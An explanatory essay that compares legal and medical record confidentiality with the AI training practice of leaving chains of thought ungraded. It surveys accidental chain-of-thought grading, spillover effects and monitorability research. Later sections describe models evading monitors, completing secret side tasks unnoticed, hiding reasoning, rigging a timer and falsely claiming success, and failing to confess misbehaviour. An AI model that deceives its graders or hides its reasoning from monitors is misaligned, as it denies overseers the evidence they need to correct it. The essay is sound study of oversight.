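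The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 extended this idea nationally. A hospital can send reports and analyses of errors to an independent patient safety organisation, which looks for patterns across hospitals. The Act generally keeps this material out of lawsuits. It does not protect the original medical record, so a hospital can't hide a chart by sending the organisation a copy. A judge can also examine the material privately and release it for a criminal case if it contains important evidence of a crime and that evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere.

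Federal privacy rules also let a therapist keep psychotherapy notes, which analyze what a patient said in a session, apart from the main chart. An insurer can't require these notes as a condition of payment, and the patient has no automatic right to read them. The diagnosis, treatment plan, medicines, test results and session times must stay in the main chart. The insurer therefore has enough information to judge the claim, and the therapist can still record uncertain hunches in the separate notes.

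The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the collection of reports in 1976. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing what they learn. The FAA may not use the reports to punish the people who filed them, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. The agency usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days.

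#### Evidence on candour

Aviation has the most encouraging figures. Denmark introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting for air traffic controllers in 2001. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic service, reported that reports rose from 15 in the previous year to 980 in the first year. Most of the increase came from kinds of event that controllers had not reported before, so the fairer comparison is reports of aircraft passing too close together, which rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Denmark made reporting compulsory at the same time, so confidentiality may not explain the whole increase.

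Results from hospitals are less encouraging. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' incident-reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. For most of the missing events, staff had not recognised the harm as something they should report, which confidentiality can't fix. Susan Scheutzow (1999) compared American states and found no sign that stronger peer-review protection led hospitals to report more disciplinary action against doctors. Disciplinary reports are only an indirect measure, though, since franker discussion might improve care without leading to discipline.

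The Supreme Court has doubted that exposure always reduces candour. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), a professor alleged discrimination after being denied tenure, and the university wanted to keep colleagues' evaluations of the professor secret. The Court unanimously ruled against the university. It accepted that some evaluators might become less frank, but thought others might support their judgements with specific examples to protect themselves against accusations of bias, which would improve the record.

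Critics also object that secrecy protects the people it is supposed to make honest. A hospital may know that a surgeon has harmed several patients, while each patient sees only their own chart. Florida voters accepted this argument in 2004 when they amended the state constitution to give patients access to records of harmful medical incidents, including peer-review records. Protecting opinions but not facts answers part of the objection, but it doesn't help a patient who needs to know that the hospital had already recognised a danger and done nothing about it.

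### Letting patients read the notes

Giving patients access to their own charts tests the opposite policy. In the OpenNotes project, which Delbanco and colleagues reported on in 2012, 105 primary care doctors in Boston, Pennsylvania and Seattle let more than 13,000 patients read their notes online for a year. Depending on the site, between 3% and 36% of the doctors said they had changed what they wrote, particularly about subjects such as mental health, drug use and obesity. No more than 21% at any site said writing notes took longer.

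Changing a note may make it more considerate or less informative. "Patient denies drinking" and "patient says she does not drink" record the same fact, but the first sounds like an accusation. Leaving out a suspicion that the patient drinks heavily could mislead the next doctor. Dobscha and colleagues (2016) surveyed mental health clinicians in American veterans' hospitals, and a majority said they now wrote in less detail. Neither survey compared the notes with the visits, so they can't show how much useful information clinicians left out.

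Since April 2021, federal rules have required most American health providers to give patients their notes without delay. Holmgren and Apathy (2022) used logs from a national records system and found no meaningful change in the length of notes or the time clinicians spent on them. This is evidence that the rules did not make clinicians in general write much less, but many already shared their notes by then, and a doctor can replace a frank sentence with a vague one of the same length. Patients also differ from opposing lawyers as readers, because they usually want the doctor's care to succeed.

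### Leaving the chain of thought unscored

The equivalent in training is to set λ, the weight on the record score, to zero and reward only the answer. Developers still read the unscored chains of thought and use other models to search them for signs of misbehaviour, whereas work-product protection bars opposing lawyers from reading a protected memo at all. NASA's reporting system is a closer match, because NASA reads the reports but the FAA can't use them to punish the author.

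The case for the policy is also stronger in training than in law. Penalising unwanted thoughts may only hide the behaviour, so developers could lose a warning they would otherwise act on.

In a post by its researchers Korbak, Carroll and Baker, OpenAI describes an "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. Anthropic says in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that it does not train against monitoring of chains of thought or activations, with two exceptions: it had filtered some example transcripts from earlier models using their chains of thought, and a technical error had let reward code read chains of thought during reinforcement learning.

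Anthropic also tries to limit indirect pressure. If a monitor catches a model lying about a test result, for example, a developer could adjust the training until the monitor no longer flags the model. That would favour models that avoid detection, even if the monitor's score was never part of the reward. To reduce this risk, Anthropic uses three separate sets of cases. When the monitor finds a problem, researchers build a simple evaluation that reproduces it. They test remedies against that evaluation but train the model on different material. They don't use the original monitor during this process, so it can serve as a fresh check afterwards.

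### Chains of thought that graders saw by mistake

The error that Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 affected about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes (individual attempts at a task) used to train Claude Mythos Preview. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases, the reward code that received the chain of thought included preference models, which score text by how much people are expected to prefer it. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic did not say what share of their episodes was affected.

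Anthropic later found more sources of exposure. Its August 2026 Risk Report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), estimates the share of training episodes with exposed chains of thought for several models:

| Model | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

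The new figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the one from April, possibly because it counts only exposed episodes that the company later trained on. The company also said it had found more leaks after believing that almost all of them were fixed. Mowshowitz therefore treats the figures as lower bounds.

#### What the exposure can show about harm

A grader may receive the chain of thought without it affecting the score. For example, a program that awards a point when a spreadsheet contains the right total may ignore the chain of thought, though a preference model probably could not ignore it as completely. The share of episodes in which the grader received the chain of thought therefore measures how often grading could have put pressure on the reasoning, and the actual pressure could be much smaller.

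In April, Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview did just as well on mathematics problems when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it did not need a hidden code in the original wording to solve them. But a paraphrase test can't detect anything the model left out of its written reasoning.

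Another test, SHADE-Arena, asks a model to carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. On attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic saw this as a modest but notable gain in control over what the chain of thought contains. Mowshowitz reports that by August the company, citing this test, believed the exposure had substantially damaged monitorability, although it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, which could explain some or all of the rise. To separate the two causes, Anthropic would need a copy of the model trained without the error.

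OpenAI later disclosed that some of its own training had exposed chains of thought to graders. It repeated the training of one affected model without the exposure and found no change in its measure of monitorability. The non-profit Redwood Research examined the evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and concluded that OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern raised by the disclosure.

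The remaining concern is that grading could suppress rare statements. Redwood Research imagines a model that mentions a desire for power in one of every thousand chains of thought exposed to the grader, and a grader that marks down only those attempts. The model could learn to stop mentioning the desire without changing the rest of its reasoning, so an average monitorability score would hardly move. A monitor might still catch the model if it planned a harmful action, but its developers would have lost evidence that it had a dangerous goal. Redwood estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the exposure had suppressed this general kind of evidence.

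Even a small influence on the reward can matter over many training attempts. Redwood assumes that the effect of grading is proportional to the chain of thought's share of the variation in reward, measured by standard deviation. If that share is one ten-thousandth, 100 million attempts would have about the same effect as 10,000 attempts graded entirely on the chain of thought. That could be enough to teach a model to avoid a subject. This rule is an approximation, and Redwood says that developers' own teams probably know much more about how training effects scale.

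Even successful suppression might affect only what a model chooses to write. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research distinguishes a model's tendency to reason in text from its need to do so. A model can omit a passing thought about whether it is being tested more easily than it can omit the working it needs to carry out a long plan. Anthropic similarly argues that a model can reason only to a limited extent about something its text never mentions. These arguments offer little reassurance about harmful acts that need no long plan, such as quietly doing a task badly.

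#### Catching the error earlier

Redwood Research argues that the error at Anthropic would have been easy to detect by reading the exact input to the grader in 100 randomly chosen attempts. If 8% of attempts were affected, the chance of all 100 being unaffected would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. The same check would probably have missed an earlier error in the training of Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than one attempt in 10,000, because the chance of finding an example would have been only about 1%.

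An automatic test could cover far more attempts. A program would change the chain of thought, leave the rest of the attempt alone, and calculate the reward again. If the reward changed by more than the grader's usual inconsistency, that would show the grader was using the chain of thought. Redwood estimated that a reasonably reliable process would take a couple of person-weeks to build.

Outsiders can't do this check. In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its chains of thought free of such pressure, judging partly from how openly its models wrote about intending to misbehave. OpenAI's own disclosure came afterwards, so frank text is poor evidence that no grader has seen it.

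### Why unscored reasoning can still change

Even without an error, the separation between answer and reasoning is incomplete. A lawyer can write a confident letter to an opponent and a doubtful memo for the file because the lawyer knows who will read each. A language model uses the same parameters, θ, to write both. If *x* is the prompt, *z* the chain of thought and *y* the answer, the probability of producing both texts is

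P(z, y | x) = P_θ(z | x) · P_θ(y | x, z)

Rewarding *y* changes θ, which appears in both factors, so the probabilities for *z* change as well. Suppose graders mark down answers that contain phrases like "I'm not sure". Training then makes the model less likely to write these phrases in its answers, and the model may also write them less often in its chain of thought, which nobody graded.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of spillover and a second mechanism. A harmless-looking chain of thought makes a harmless-looking answer more likely, so rewarding such answers also favours harmless-looking reasoning. The researchers reduced both effects with two changes. They had separate models write the reasoning and the answer, so that updating one model's parameters didn't change the other's, and they applied the penalty for a bad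 answer only to the answer's tokens. Together, these changes gave a better trade-off between monitorability and performance than ordinary training, but the first requires developers to train and run two models.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that spillover matters more than the accidents. Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, mainly because they don't distinguish strongly between the space for thinking and the space for answering.

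The effects of pressure can also pass from one model to the next. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned to imitate transcripts from older models, which had learned from still older ones. Anthropic says the earliest models in this line had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Setting λ to zero today would not remove inherited habits, just as old billing text stayed in medical notes after the payment rules changed.

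Recent models also respond to what they are told about their readers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted by Gizmodo, reports that in one evaluation the model could write a disproportionately shorter chain of thought if researchers just told it that a monitor was present. This resembles the prediction in *Hickman* that people would not write down thoughts that others could read. Leaving the text unscored may not prevent this, because a monitor can discourage writing even if it doesn't affect any reward.

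OpenAI found that models of the Astra class could evade its monitors when instructed to, although it saw no sign that they hid reasoning inside unrelated text. It says preserving monitorability remains a core research goal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Neither result shows that grading caused these abilities, since better control over text could come with greater general ability.

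A model may not write down all of its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, which lets the network pass its internal results through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) worry that this lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. One critic, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, said the design appeared to cross one of the industry's few red lines. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that monitoring could become more challenging, but for reasons that do not depend on such design changes. A promise not to grade the chain of thought protects what a model writes there, but does not encourage the model to write down more of its reasoning.

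### Asking for a separate confession

A developer who does not grade the chain of thought can still ask the model for an honest report afterwards. OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, published in December 2025, tested this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. The model answers a request as usual, then receives a second request to list the instructions it was supposed to follow, say whether it followed each one, and mention any doubts. A grader scores this confession only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the original answer.

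Suppose a model has to make a program run faster, but it changes the timer and claims success. If the grader for the answer misses the trick, the model keeps that reward whether or not it confesses. Admitting the trick earns a second reward, which the model risks losing if it denies the trick. The method assumes that telling the truth is the easiest way to satisfy the confession's grader. That is likely when the evidence is plain in the transcript, but less likely when a convincing lie would be as hard to check as the truth.

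The researchers tested the model in situations designed to provoke it into inventing facts, breaking instructions, scheming or exploiting faulty rewards. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That share includes cases in which the model behaved well, so a model that misbehaved 20% of the time would have concealed or missed 22% of its misbehaviour. Training made confessions only modestly more honest, because the model often confessed without it. In many of the failures to confess, the model seems not to have realised that it had done anything wrong.

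A model that can see the transcript has an advantage over one that has to predict its own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models only a general description of a situation and asked how they would act. Their answers barely correlated with what they did (0.04), and they understated their harmful behaviour. The models did better when they compared two situations (0.22), but much of that seemed to come from general knowledge of AI assistants. A confession about a particular answer can point to a line of code or an instruction the model broke, which a grader can check.

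Anthropic has used a related exercise, in which a model starts from a transcript where the misbehaviour has already happened and learns to admit it. A mistake in one such dataset shows why it matters to train the model on the admission and not on the misbehaviour. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, an early version of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 learned from every part of the transcripts, including the misbehaviour. That version was about twice as likely as Mythos Preview at a similar stage to continue a harmful response that someone else had begun. Anthropic fixed the mistake and restarted training from an earlier point.

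Unlike a privileged record, a confession is written for the grader, which asks for it and scores its content. Fortenbaugh wrote his notes to prepare a case, and the law kept them from his opponent. The model's only protection is that an admission can't reduce the reward for its answer, which resembles the waived penalty for a pilot who reports to NASA. But NASA doesn't pay pilots according to how honest their reports seem, so a pilot has less reason than a model to write what a reader would find convincing.

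A confession also mainly describes what the model did, while a chain of thought may contain the reasoning that led to it. A model could truthfully admit that it changed the timer without usefully explaining why. Developers who used confessions to check behaviour would have less reason to grade the chain of thought for that purpose, but they would still need it to look for the model's reasons.
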